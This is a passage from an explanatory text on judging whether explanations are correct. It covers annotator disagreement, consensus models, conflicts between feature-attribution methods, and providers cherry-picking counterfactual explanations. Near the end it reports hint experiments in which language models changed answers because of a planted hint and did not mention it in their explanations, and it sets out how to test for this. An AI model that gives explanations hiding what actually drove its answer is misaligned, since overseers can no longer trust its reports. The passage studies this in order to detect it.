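Zuo and colleagues also trained two small language models to predict how 100 other people had labelled similar items. Removing the errors that the VariErr annotators had found in their own work made these predictions worse, increasing the distance between the predicted and actual shares of people choosing each label from about .17 to .25. Removing the labels that the language models rejected helped predict the labels themselves, but seldom brought the shares closer.

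This shows that cleaning a set of grades can move it further from what a crowd would say, so an evaluator has to decide whether they want cleaned grades or grades that match the crowd's. The annotators may still have been right to withdraw their labels. The 100 people gave their answers without a second look, so their shares include slips as well as valid readings. Removing errors also left fewer labels to learn from. Zuo and colleagues warn that models may screen out minority views, and suggest keeping low-scoring labels as ambiguous cases for someone to review.

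### The same verdict for different reasons

Graders who agree can also be wrong, or right for different reasons. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the VariErr explanations into eight kinds of reasoning, such as using world knowledge or pointing out that the text doesn't mention something. It does the same for LiveNLI, a similar set of explanations by crowdworkers, and compares four people from each.

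When all four VariErr annotators chose the same label, two of them gave the same kind of reason 76% of the time. In LiveNLI the figure was 62%, barely above the 60% for items where the four annotators split evenly between two labels. Agreement on the label was therefore a poor predictor of agreement on the reason.

In one LiveNLI item, the first statement says that an author began with some hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and about what evidence would support or contradict them. The second says that the hunches weren't realistic. One annotator chose "contradiction" because someone who plans to write about a topic probably knows enough to have sensible ideas about it. Another also chose "contradiction", but only because the text did not call the hunches unrealistic. That is a reason for "neutral", which a third annotator chose on much the same grounds.

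The second annotator agreed with the majority, so a check for disagreement would have missed the problem. Graders who agree about an explanation of Ana's refusal can also be mistaken, so an evaluator should check the reasons for some of their shared verdicts too.

### Does a panel share one answer key?

Checking answers one by one doesn't show whether graders differ systematically. They may all be looking for the same answer, with some better at finding it, or some may consistently read the questions differently. The second case calls for more than one answer key.

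Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe both possibilities with a model of measurement error. If there is one true answer, a grader's tendency to give it is

tendency = shared truth + item difficulty + grader's habits + momentary slip

Difficult items mislead everyone. Habits, such as being strict, affect all of one person's grades, while a slip due to tiredness or distraction affects only one. If there are several true answers, the model replaces the shared truth with a personal one:

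personal truth = shared truth + this grader's reading of this item

A grader who thinks of last year whenever an applicant asks about a refusal is interpreting such questions consistently. The model treats this habit as part of the grader's interpretation and separates it from carelessness.

To find out which version fits, Chew and colleagues analysed who accepted whose answers in VariErr's second round. They modelled the log-odds that a judge accepts an answer, meaning the logarithm of the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection:

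log-odds = average + author + judge + item + author–judge pair

The last term measures whether a judge accepts a particular author's answers unusually often, given the judge's strictness and the general quality of the author's answers. If there is one correct answer, differences between items should be much larger than the other differences. If there are several, differences between authors and between judge-author pairs should be much larger than differences between items.

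The table gives the variance of each part. The last column, calculated from these figures, gives the chance of acceptance when that part is one standard deviation below or above average and everything else is average.

| Source | Variance | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 | 76% to 97% |
| Item | 0.94 | 78% to 96% |
| Author–judge pair | 0.23 | 86% to 94% |
| Author | 0.02 | 89% to 92% |

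Chew and colleagues conclude that several truths describe these data better than one, but the evidence is mixed. Authors and pairs together have a variance of 0.25, about a quarter of the variance between items, while their own test for several truths requires the reverse. The largest differences are between judges, but judges who agree on the right answer can still differ in how strictly they accept explanations of it.

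The differences between pairs are harder to explain by strictness, but there were only four people and 16 pairs. In four of the pairs, someone judged their own answers. If people tend to accept their own answers, this alone would produce some variation between pairs. An evaluator who uses this test on a panel of graders should leave out self-judgments or give them their own term.

Another result is more useful for separating errors from different readings. Chew and colleagues called an item ambiguous if the annotators had accepted more than one label for it. People had about nine times higher odds of departing from the consensus label on ambiguous items, which is almost true by definition. But when they did, their odds of later withdrawing their answer were about a third lower. They mostly thought they had been right, which is consistent with the items having more than one reading.

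The annotators also differed a lot in how readily they withdrew answers. The model estimated that someone one standard deviation above average would withdraw about 21% of their answers, and someone one standard deviation below about 2%. The number of withdrawn answers therefore depends partly on how self-critical the annotators are. The rate of random mistakes could not be estimated from the data, because the two "trials" in the analysis were two ways of scoring the same answers, not separate attempts.

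### Working out the key and the graders' skill together

Anthropologists have a similar problem when they ask people about their culture and don't know the answers in advance. *Cultural consensus theory* estimates the answers from how much people agree. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) compares the method to working out the answer key to a test while grading the people who took it.

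Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, set out the original model. It assumes that each question has one correct answer for everyone, that people answer independently, and that all the questions are equally hard. Each person has a *competence* D, the probability that they know the answer to a question. If they don't know it, they guess, and are equally likely to choose any of the L options. The chance that persons 1 and 2 give the same answer is then

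D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) ÷ L

With two options, such as accept and reject, we can find D₁D₂ by doubling the share of matching answers and subtracting 1. One pair of people isn't enough to find D₁ and D₂ separately, but three people are. Suppose that graders 1 and 2 agree on 86% of explanations, graders 1 and 3 on 72.5%, and graders 2 and 3 on 70%. The three products are 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40, so

D₁ = √(0.72 × 0.45 ÷ 0.40) = 0.9

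So D₂ is 0.8 and D₃ is 0.5. With more people, there are more equations than unknowns, so a computer finds the values that fit best.

The model then gives more weight to people with higher competence. Someone with a competence of 0.8 is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, including lucky guesses, and someone with a competence of 0.2 is right 60% of the time. Suppose one grader with a competence of 0.8 rejects an explanation and two with a competence of 0.2 accept it. The first grader's verdict favours rejection by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the other two verdicts together favour acceptance by (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25. If both verdicts were equally likely to begin with, the odds are 9/2.25 = 4 to 1 for rejection, so there is an 80% chance that the lone grader is right.

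Romney and colleagues tested the method by giving 41 students 40 true-or-false questions on general knowledge. Its estimates of the students' competence correlated .93 with estimates based on the real answers. The method also recovered the right answer to every question except one. Most of the students believed that Burton starred in the film *Spartacus* (it was Kirk Douglas), so the method marked this as true. Romney and colleagues admit that nobody can completely guard against such errors.

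The calculation can also overrate lenient graders, because it assumes that people who don't know an answer are equally likely to guess each option. Two graders who accept every explanation without reading it will always agree, so the formula gives them a competence of 1.

### The eigenvalue test

Cultural consensus theory also includes a check on whether there is a single answer key. It starts with a table of the agreement between each pair of people, corrected for guessing. Each *eigenvalue* of this table measures how much of the pattern one independent dimension accounts for. If everyone is trying to match the same key, one dimension should account for most of the agreement, so the first eigenvalue should be several times the second. In the general knowledge test, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71.

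Suppose that four graders all agree with each other at a level of .8.

| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 | Grader 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 1 | .8 | .8 | .8 |
| Grader 2 | .8 | 1 | .8 | .8 |
| Grader 3 | .8 | .8 | 1 | .8 |
| Grader 4 | .8 | .8 | .8 | 1 |

The eigenvalues are 3.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so a single key fits well. Now suppose that graders 1 and 2 always compare Ana and other applicants with someone like Ben, while graders 3 and 4 always compare each applicant with the same applicant a year earlier. The two graders in each pair agree at .8, but graders from different pairs agree no more often than they would by chance.

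| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 | Grader 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 1 | .8 | 0 | 0 |
| Grader 2 | .8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grader 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | .8 |
| Grader 4 | 0 | 0 | .8 | 1 |

The eigenvalues are now 1.8, 1.8, 0.2 and 0.2. Two dimensions are equally important, and one key can't account for both. (Romney and colleagues estimate the numbers on the diagonal instead of setting them to 1. This makes the first two eigenvalues 3.2 and 0 for the first panel, and 1.6 and 1.6 for the second, so the conclusion is the same.)

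The test works less well when the groups are unequal. If nine of ten graders agree with each other at .8 and the other agrees with none of them beyond chance, the first two eigenvalues are 7.4 and 1. That looks like a single answer key, and the dissenting grader gets a competence of about zero, whether they are careless or the only person who noticed which foil the question intended.

It can also miss groups that change from one question to the next. Suppose four graders each choose between two foils at random for every question and always name the right cause for the foil they chose. Any two of them will agree half the time, which is what chance predicts, so all four eigenvalues will be about 1. The evaluator might conclude that the graders know nothing, although none of them has made a mistake. The foils they recorded would show that they disagreed only when they chose different foils.

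*Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) offers an alternative to comparing the eigenvalues. The original model also needs answers in categories, such as accept and reject, but *Cultural consensus theory* (Weller, 2007) describes an informal version that gives similar information with fewer assumptions.

If the test suggests more than one key, later versions of the theory can estimate several. In the version that Gürkan and Suchow build on, each person belongs to a group, and each group has its own key. The model estimates the groups, their keys and each person's competence together. This would suit the two pairs of graders above, but not graders who change foils between questions, because the model requires each person to follow the same key throughout.

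### A model that allows only one truth

In 1979, Alexander Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a model that Chew and colleagues call seminal in work on crowdsourcing. It assumes that every item has one true label and estimates how often each person makes each kind of error. It can start from the majority verdicts, use them to estimate everyone's error rates, use those rates to improve the verdicts, and repeat the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

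Dawid and Skene's model has separate rates for different errors, so it can distinguish a strict grader, who rejects many good explanations, from a lenient one, who accepts many bad ones. The basic version of cultural consensus theory gives each person only one number, but the theory includes a test of whether everyone shares an answer key, which Dawid and Skene's model assumes.

This matters when a question doesn't state its foil. Suppose three of five graders compare each applicant with someone like Ben, and the other two compare each applicant with the same applicant a year earlier. The two will often accept explanations about debt that the three reject. A model that assumes one correct grade per item will probably treat the majority's grades as correct and estimate that the other two graders are too lenient. If the evaluator then gives those two graders less weight, the scores will mostly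 reflect the majority's foil, even though nobody decided it was the right one.

The assumption is much more reasonable once the foil is fixed. The question of whether Ana's debt explains why the lender refused her but approved Ben has one right answer, and the model can help identify who tends to get such questions wrong. If a question allows two foils, the evaluator can treat each explanation-foil pair as a separate item.

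### Groups that share a mistake

None of these methods can tell a group with a different but valid reading from a group with a shared mistake. Chew and colleagues treat their test as evidence, not proof, of several valid readings. They point out that two annotators may keep agreeing because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same examples, and that experts may form one group and beginners another.

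Annotators' individual habits can be very stable. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained a program to identify which of the four VariErr annotators had written an answer. It was right 57% of the time when given one answer and 96% of the time when given 50 from the same person, compared with 25% for guessing. The program used both the labels and the wording of the explanations, so it probably relied partly on writing style. A grader who always makes the same mistake would be just as easy to identify.

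Panels of model judges need particular care because they can pass the eigenvalue test with an answer key that people don't share. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) gave ten language models questions from a survey of people's values in ten countries. On questions about science and technology, the models agreed with each other more closely than people did. The first dimension accounted for 15 to 20 percentage points more of the variation among models than among people. Yet the models' consensus matched the human one on only 36% to 48% of these questions. Pothugunta and Lalor also stress that high competence only means being close to the majority, not knowing more.

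Suppose two of four graders forget to check the foil and accept any figure that lowered an applicant's score, while the other two accept only figures that differ from the foil's. Each pair may agree well internally and badly with the other, and all four may stand by their grades a month later. The statistics could look the same if the question had two valid readings. But if the question compares Ana with Ben, the lender's rule shows that her debt contributes nothing to the gap between their scores, so the first two graders are wrong to accept it. Someone has to check what caused the gap to tell this kind of error from a second valid reading.

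### A decision procedure

The following procedure combines the tests for causes from earlier sections with the two kinds of second review in VariErr. Nobody has tested the whole procedure. It considers one answer at a time. An answer here is a cause that a grader named or accepted, together with the foil that the grader recorded.

| Step | Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the cause real? | Error |
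| 2 | Does it account for the fact rather than the foil? Use the stated foil if there is one, and otherwise the one the grader recorded. | Error |
| 3 | Does the question allow that foil? | Error: the grader answered a different question |
| 4 | Does the grader stand by the answer on a second look? | Ask why, and repeat steps 1 to 3 |
| 5 | Do other graders accept it once they know the foil? | Ask why, and repeat steps 1 to 3 |

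If two graders give different answers and both answers pass steps 1 to 3, the disagreement is legitimate. Steps 4 and 5 come last because they only show what people think. They are good at revealing slips and overlooked facts, but they can't make a false cause true. They matter most when the evidence for the first two steps is weak.

A grader who rejects an explanation is claiming that it fails one of the first two steps for their foil, so the evaluator should check that claim. For step 3, the evaluator needs the list of allowed foils, which the evaluator wrote before anyone read the explanations.

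Suppose Ana asks, "Why did the lender refuse me?", and the list allows two foils, Ben and Ana herself last year. Three graders give the answers below. The figures for step 2 come from the lender's rule, and the results for steps 4 and 5 are invented.

| Step | "Short credit history", compared with Ben | "Too much debt", compared with last year | "Too much debt", compared with Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
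| 1. Real cause? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Fits the foil? | Yes: it lowers her score by 6 compared with his | Yes: it lowers her score by 8 compared with last year | No: they owe the same |
| 3. Foil allowed? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Grader stands by it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Others who accept it | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Result | Correct | Correct | Error |

The first two graders disagree legitimately. The third made an error, even though they use the same words as the second and most of their colleagues accept the answer. A majority vote would have swapped the verdicts in the last two columns. The evaluator would normally stop at step 2 for the third answer, but the votes are still useful because they show that several graders need to practise comparing the fact with the foil.

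If Ana had asked why the lender refused her but approved Ben, the second answer would fail at step 2 as well, because the foil she stated would replace the one the grader had in mind.

With real events, the evaluator often can't settle step 1 or 2. Two graders may agree that the question is why India had a famine when another country didn't, but disagree about whether India had smaller food reserves. Their claims can't both be true, so this isn't a legitimate disagreement in the sense used here, but the evaluator could only guess which grader is wrong. The evaluator should record the case as unresolved, separate from errors and legitimate disagreements, and note what evidence would settle it.

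Running all five steps on every grade would take a lot of time. The first three are needed wherever graders disagree, and on a random sample of the cases where they agree, since shared mistakes would otherwise go unnoticed. The second look can be limited to cases still in doubt after that. VariErr's annotators took just under two minutes per item for their second look, but they had only one or two sentences to read for each label. Checking the causes of a real event will usually take longer.

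## Grading explanations of a model's own output

An explanation of a model's output is easier to check than an explanation of a famine, because the grader can change an input, run the model again and see what happens. Even so, methods for explaining outputs often contradict each other. Some contradictions are errors, and others arise because the methods use different foils.

### Feature attribution and the disagreement problem

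*Feature attribution* gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to one output. Features might be an applicant's income and debt, the words of a text, or the pixels of an image. One common method, LIME, makes many small changes to the input and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which Lee and colleagues also use to divide credit among causes. Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes.

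Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied cases where such methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often run into this. Most counted two explanations as disagreeing if they differed in their top features, the order of those features, or the direction of their effects. Nearly all thought the raw numbers were not comparable between methods.

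Krishna and colleagues turned these views into six measures. The invented example below shows the top three features from each of two explanations of the same loan refusal.

| Rank | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt lowers the score | Debt lowers the score |
| 2 | Income lowers the score | Credit history lowers the score |
| 3 | Credit history raises the score | Income lowers the score |

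*Feature agreement* is the share of top features that appear in both lists (3/3 here). *Rank agreement* counts only features in the same position (1/3), *sign agreement* counts only those with the same direction (2/3), and *signed rank agreement* counts only those that match on both (1/3). The other two measures compare the order of any features the user cares about. *Pairwise rank agreement* is the share of pairs in the same order (2/3), and *rank correlation* is Spearman's coefficient (0.5).

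Researchers applied six explanation methods to models trained on four datasets. For a neural network trained on data describing criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for at least some defendants. For news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP shared 95% of their top patches, but two gradient methods that score single pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001.

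In a separate study, 25 people saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. Their most common reasons were that one method was better in general (33%) or that one explanation matched their intuition (32%). Fourteen of them had met such conflicts in their own work. Of these, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two used a measure of accuracy. The paper's main figure, that 86% had only arbitrary methods or none, appears to be based on 12 of these 14 people.

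Low agreement doesn't show that either explanation is wrong. In Krishna and colleagues' results for the defendants, a method called Gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The invented lender's rule illustrates a possible reason. For every applicant, Gradient gives the rule's weights, which are 3 for income, 2 for credit history and −2 for debt. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over similar inputs, which gives the same numbers. Gradient × Input multiplies the weights by Ana's figures and gives 12, 4 and −10. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along the path from a reference input to Ana's, and gives the same result as Gradient × Input if the reference is all zeros.

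The first pair of methods measures how much one more unit of each feature would change Ana's score, while the second shows how her figures brought the score from 0 to 6. Both answers are correct. Most of the models in the study were more complicated than this rule, so for them the difference in questions may be only part of the explanation.

### A baseline is a foil

The reference input is the *baseline*. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, point out that attributions measured from a baseline are contrastive explanations. They add up to

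output for this input − output for the baseline

so they explain why the model gave this output rather than the one it gives for the baseline.

Under the lender's rule, the order in which we replace the baseline's figures with Ana's does not affect the Shapley values, because replacing the income, for example, always changes the score by 3 times the difference in income. Each Shapley value is therefore the feature's weight times the difference between Ana's figure and the baseline's, as already calculated for her three foils. Credit history has the largest value if the baseline is Ben, debt if it is Ana last year, and income if it is the average applicant. Feature agreement on the top feature is 0 for every pair of these explanations, although all three are correct. Credit history even changes sign, contributing −6 against Ben and +2 against Ana last year. A data scientist interviewed by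 Krishna and colleagues called a conflict of this sort, about the effect of a bankruptcy on a loan denial, "a clear disagreement".

A baseline can also be a foil that nobody has in mind. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that many gradient tools use a baseline of all zeros. An applicant with no income, credit history or debt would score 0 and be refused too, so comparing Ana with them can't explain why the lender refused her. Sarpong and Commey think that dependence on the baseline is a fault only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the only correct one.

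SHAP normally averages over many baselines. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), the foil is then the model's average output, which may not be the output for any real case. Averaging can also hide differences between individual comparisons. With Ben and last year's Ana as two equally weighted baselines, Ana's attributions are 0 for income, −2 for credit history and −4 for debt. Debt ranks as the most important feature, even though it plays no part in the comparison with Ben. In a model of bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day had a very small average attribution but was the most important feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons.

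They recommend choosing the baseline to suit the question. In one of their tests, a model predicted whether borrowers would default, and a high-income applicant's predicted risk was too high for a loan. When the baseline was all applications, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. When the baseline was accepted applications only, the attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts was the most important feature with both baselines.

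The method also needs a rule for how to treat an "absent" feature. Merrick and Taly imagine a company that hires every man and no women, and a male applicant who is good at lifting. One version of SHAP calculates the model's expected output when only some of his features are known. All the good lifters in the example are men, so knowing that he lifts well makes hiring more likely, and lifting gets as much credit as being male. Another version replaces his lifting ability without changing his sex, and gives lifting no credit. If the question is what the model used, only the second answer is right. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, also found that some versions give credit to features the model never uses. They propose a version that compares the input with a single chosen baseline.

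Explanation methods also disagree when features interact. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that includes the term 3 × A × B, where B is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Suppose A is 2 and B is 1, so the term is 6. A method that looks at A alone and averages over B gives A an effect of 0. A method that removes A while keeping B gives it 6, and Shapley values split the 6 evenly between A and B, so A gets 3. If we compare only cases where B is 1, all three methods give A the full 6. GRANITE searches for groups of cases like this, in which the methods agree. For a single case, a foil with the same value of B also makes the methods agree.

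### Separating different questions from noise and bugs

Two attributions can also differ because one of them is unreliable. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features. The next steps are to compare their baselines and how they treat absent features, and then to measure how rough each approximation is. A disagreement counts as real only if it remains after these steps. The table lists a few more checks.

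| Possible source | Check | If this is the source |
|---|---|---|
| Different outputs or features | See whether both explain the score or the decision, and single words or whole sentences | Neither is wrong |
| Different baselines or treatment of absent features | Rerun both with the same settings | Reject the one whose baseline doesn't fit the stated foil |
| Different models | Confirm the exact version that made the decision | Reject the one for the other model |
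| Sampling noise | Rerun with new random seeds | Don't rely on either single run |
| Rough approximation | Use more samples or steps, and check the total | Reject the rougher one |
| Bug, or a method that ignores the model | Try it on a model with a known rule, and on one with random weights | Reject it |

The first row matters even in the loan case. If Ana compares herself with herself a year ago, her longer credit history contributes +2 to her score. But if the output is the decision instead, her history contributes nothing, because changing it never alters the decision in this comparison, and her debt accounts for the whole result.

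Two models can make the same decisions for different reasons. A second lender might subtract debt from years of credit history and approve anyone whose result is −1 or more. This lender would also refuse Ana and approve Ben, last year's Ana, and the average applicant, but without using income. "Your income is below average" would therefore be a faithful explanation of the first lender's refusal but not the second's. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to different models that make the same predictions and finds that the attributions can still differ.

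Noise can change an explanation substantially. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP twice on the same model and the same refused credit application, and the two lists of top three features had nothing in common. The model's confidence in its prediction was high, so high confidence doesn't guarantee a stable explanation. SHAP usually fills in absent features from a random sample of other cases, and a new sample can change the result. To find the source of the instability, Hwang and colleagues compared rerunning SHAP on one model with retraining the model while keeping the SHAP settings fixed. Retraining generally made more difference on small datasets, and rerunning SHAP did on large ones.

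Using a few typical cases instead of a random sample made the results steadier, but the results could be far from those for the full data. A grader shouldn't take steadiness as a sign of accuracy here, because using the typical cases changes the baseline and therefore the question being answered.

A confidence interval shows whether the sample is big enough. For an average over N baselines it is

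average attribution ± 1.96 × standard deviation ÷ √N

In the bicycle model, Merrick and Taly estimated an attribution of −10 for the hour of the day using 100 baselines, with an interval from −36 to 15. Using the full test set, they got an interval from 0.0 to 5.1. The first estimate had the wrong sign, but its interval included both negative and positive values, so readers could see that the sign was uncertain.

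We can often detect a rough approximation of Integrated Gradients because its attributions don't add up to the change in the model's output. Sarpong and Commey use the function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 to about 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1. Since x is the only feature, its attribution should be about 0.993. Taking the gradient at the end of each step gives 0.03 with one step, 0.77 with ten, and 0.97 with 100.

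An attribution can add up correctly and still be wrong, so it helps to test the method on a model whose rule is known, like the lender's. Another test replaces the model's weights with random ones. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the model learned, but a method that passes may still be uninformative. Sarpong and Commey report that guided backpropagation, a method for highlighting parts of images, failed this test.

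Rule-based explanations, such as "if debt is over 4, refuse", need similar checks. *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations* (Bobek and Mozolewski, 2026) shows that rules can each be accurate near the case they explain but contradict each other where they overlap. A grader should ask which cases a rule is meant to cover. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that displays such rules beside three attribution methods. Users can then investigate conflicts instead of picking a favourite method, but they still have to work out which explanation is right.

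### Several explanations of one image

Sometimes one method finds several explanations for the same output and the same foil. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2024) defines an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that is enough to produce the same label when a plain colour covers the rest of the image. Removing any part of a minimal set loses the label. Consider a classifier that answers "green" if at least two of an image's four pixels are green. For an all-green image, any two pixels form an explanation, so there are six explanations.

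One program found several explanations with no pixels in common for 96% of the images in a standard photograph dataset, compared with 11% for earlier work. The rate depends on the images. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) used a related program that can also find several explanations, but none of the images in its medical datasets had more than one.

One photograph in the 2024 study shows a tennis player, and the classifier labelled it "tennis racket". Part of the racket was enough on its own to produce this label, and so were the player's shorts. The shorts are therefore a correct explanation of the output, and they reveal a fault in the classifier that the racket would not. A grader who compares explanations with what a person would point to will reject the shorts. The grader can confirm that the shorts are enough by covering everything else in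 the photograph and running the classifier again.

If the foil is a fully covered image, the racket and the shorts each explain the label, just as the rain and the sprinkler each explain the wet lawn. Either answer is acceptable, and a full account names both. If the question is instead what would have to be missing for the classifier to stop answering "tennis racket", covering only the racket may not be enough, because the shorts could still produce the label. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) distinguishes sets of pixels that are sufficient for a label from sets that are necessary for it. An answer key for images should state which of the two it requires.

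Two explanations can use different pixels and still look the same to a person. For example, the odd-numbered strips of a picture of a dog and the even-numbered strips both show the dog. Chockler and colleagues avoid counting such cases twice by working with patches large enough for people to tell apart. Covering most of an image also makes it unlike anything in the training data. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) warns that the classifier may then have very little confidence in its label. A grader should record the confidence and try a second covering colour to see if the result holds.

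### When the provider chooses which explanation to show

If a decision has several true explanations, whoever explains it can choose the most convenient one. Ana could get the 4 more points she needs by cutting her debt from 5 to 3, lengthening her credit history from two years to four, or raising her income from 4 to about 5.3. Each is a valid counterfactual explanation that changes one figure, so a rule to report the explanation with the fewest changes would still let the lender pick any of them.

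Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give a more worrying example. A lender tells Alice that she would have got a loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. That is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender claims to prefer explanations with the fewest changes, so it should have cited her sex instead. Hinns and colleagues define an explanation as *cherry-picked* if another available explanation ranks higher on the provider's real criterion.

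An auditor sees only the criterion that the provider states, and the provider may have chosen it after looking at the explanations. In one example, an explanation that mentions gender ranks higher under the criterion of fewest changes, but one that doesn't mention it ranks higher under another common criterion, the overall distance between the two cases. A provider who wants to hide the role of gender can announce the second criterion.

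One test of detection used a model of people's incomes. The provider claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes, but secretly avoided explanations that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the code and could rerun everything. None of the first 10 explanations showed a problem, but eight of the first 100 made more changes than necessary. At that rate, an audit of 10 random cases would miss the problem 43% of the time, and an auditor would need to check 36 cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one such explanation.

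Cherry-picking is harder to detect without the exact settings. Many programs search for counterfactuals partly at random, and this randomness changes the results as much as cherry-picking does. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the explanations that avoided the sensitive features made fewer changes on average than the unrestricted ones. Even full access shows only that the stated procedure could have produced an explanation, and the provider may still have tried other, undisclosed procedures. Hinns and colleagues therefore want providers to fix the procedure and the random seeds in advance.

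Auditors can also stop the provider from choosing among correct answers by stating the foil. If Alice asks why the lender refused her when it would have approved a man with the same income and work history, only her gender can answer the question. When grading an individual explanation, the grader should assess whether it is true separately from how it was selected. What the lender told Alice was true, so the grader should not call it false, but should record that the lender broke its own rule for choosing explanations.

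### Testing a language model's account of its own answer

A language model can explain its answers in ordinary sentences, but these explanations may not be faithful. A *counterfactual test of faithfulness* checks one possible influence at a time:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Add one thing to the prompt, such as a word or a hint, and ask again.
3. If the answer changes, check that the addition caused the change.
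4. See whether the model's explanation of the new answer mentions the addition.

Sarpong and Commey describe a similar test for feature attribution. Researchers train a model on data with a planted shortcut, confirm that the model uses the shortcut, and check whether the attribution method finds it.

The third step is necessary because a model's answers can vary from run to run. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 30 of 100 questions when given a hint, but makes the same switch on 6 when asked again without the hint. Then the hint probably caused only about 24 of the switches. If the model mentions the hint in 12 of these, the rate of mention is 50%, not the 40% we would get by dividing by 30.

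A model can also score well on the rate of mentions by mentioning everything. In the following invented results, each model received 100 added words, 20 of which changed its answer.

| | Mentions of the 20 words that changed the answer | Mentions of the 80 that did not | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15 | 24 | .37 |
| Model B | 18 | 48 | .25 |

Model B's explanations leave out fewer of the words that changed its answer, but a mention is a weaker sign that the word changed the answer. The *phi coefficient* measures the strength of this link as the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it.

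Noah Siegel and colleagues used this measure to compare dozens of models in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (2025). Larger models gave more faithful explanations. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, mostly changed how much the explanations mentioned. Explanations that mentioned more left out fewer influential words but included more irrelevant ones, and there was little sign that tuning improved both at once.

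Tests with hints have found that models often fail to mention the hint when explaining their answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. Models often switched to A on the next question and almost never gave the pattern as a reason. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, so these figures don't describe current ones.

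### When a model leaves out a hint

Suppose a multiple-choice question includes the remark "A professor I know thinks it's C." The model answers C and gives an argument from the content of the question, without mentioning the professor. Over many runs, it chooses the options at these rates:

| | Without the remark | With the remark |
|---|---|---|
| B | 55% | 25% |
| C | 40% | 70% |
| D | 5% | 5% |

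If the aim is to explain why the model now usually answers C, when it usually answered B without the remark, the explanation is wrong. Only the remark changed, so the content of the question can't account for the different answer. Hint tests use this contrast, and the omission rates above apply to it.

The verdict may be different if someone asks why the model chose C rather than D. The odds of C against D were already 8 to 1 without the remark, and 14 to 1 with it. Something else in the question therefore favoured C over D, and an explanation that names it can be correct even if it omits the remark, which had a smaller influence. Now suppose that a second question contained the same remark about the professor, but the model rejected the professor's answer there. If someone asks why the model went along with the professor on one question and not the other, the remark can't explain the difference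 because both prompts contained it, so the explanation must lie in how the questions themselves differ.

An explanation that relies on a made-up argument fails under either contrast. If the model says it chose C over D because of a date in the question, the grader should change or remove the date and see whether the preference for C weakens. If the preference doesn't weaken, the explanation fails on this contrast too, however convincing the argument is.

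A student who asks "Why C?" may want to know what is wrong with D. Someone deciding whether to trust the model needs to know that it would probably have answered B without the professor's opinion. When looking for hidden influences, the evaluator should therefore include the no-hint case among the allowed foils and grade it separately. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as mentioning the professor's remark. "The professor suggests C, but let me work it out" refers to the remark but implies that it had no effect, so it should fail if the remark changed the answer.

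### Circuits that fit equally well

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to explain a network's outputs by what happens inside it. They look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that produces a certain behaviour by itself. To test one, they disable everything outside it and check that the behaviour stays the same.

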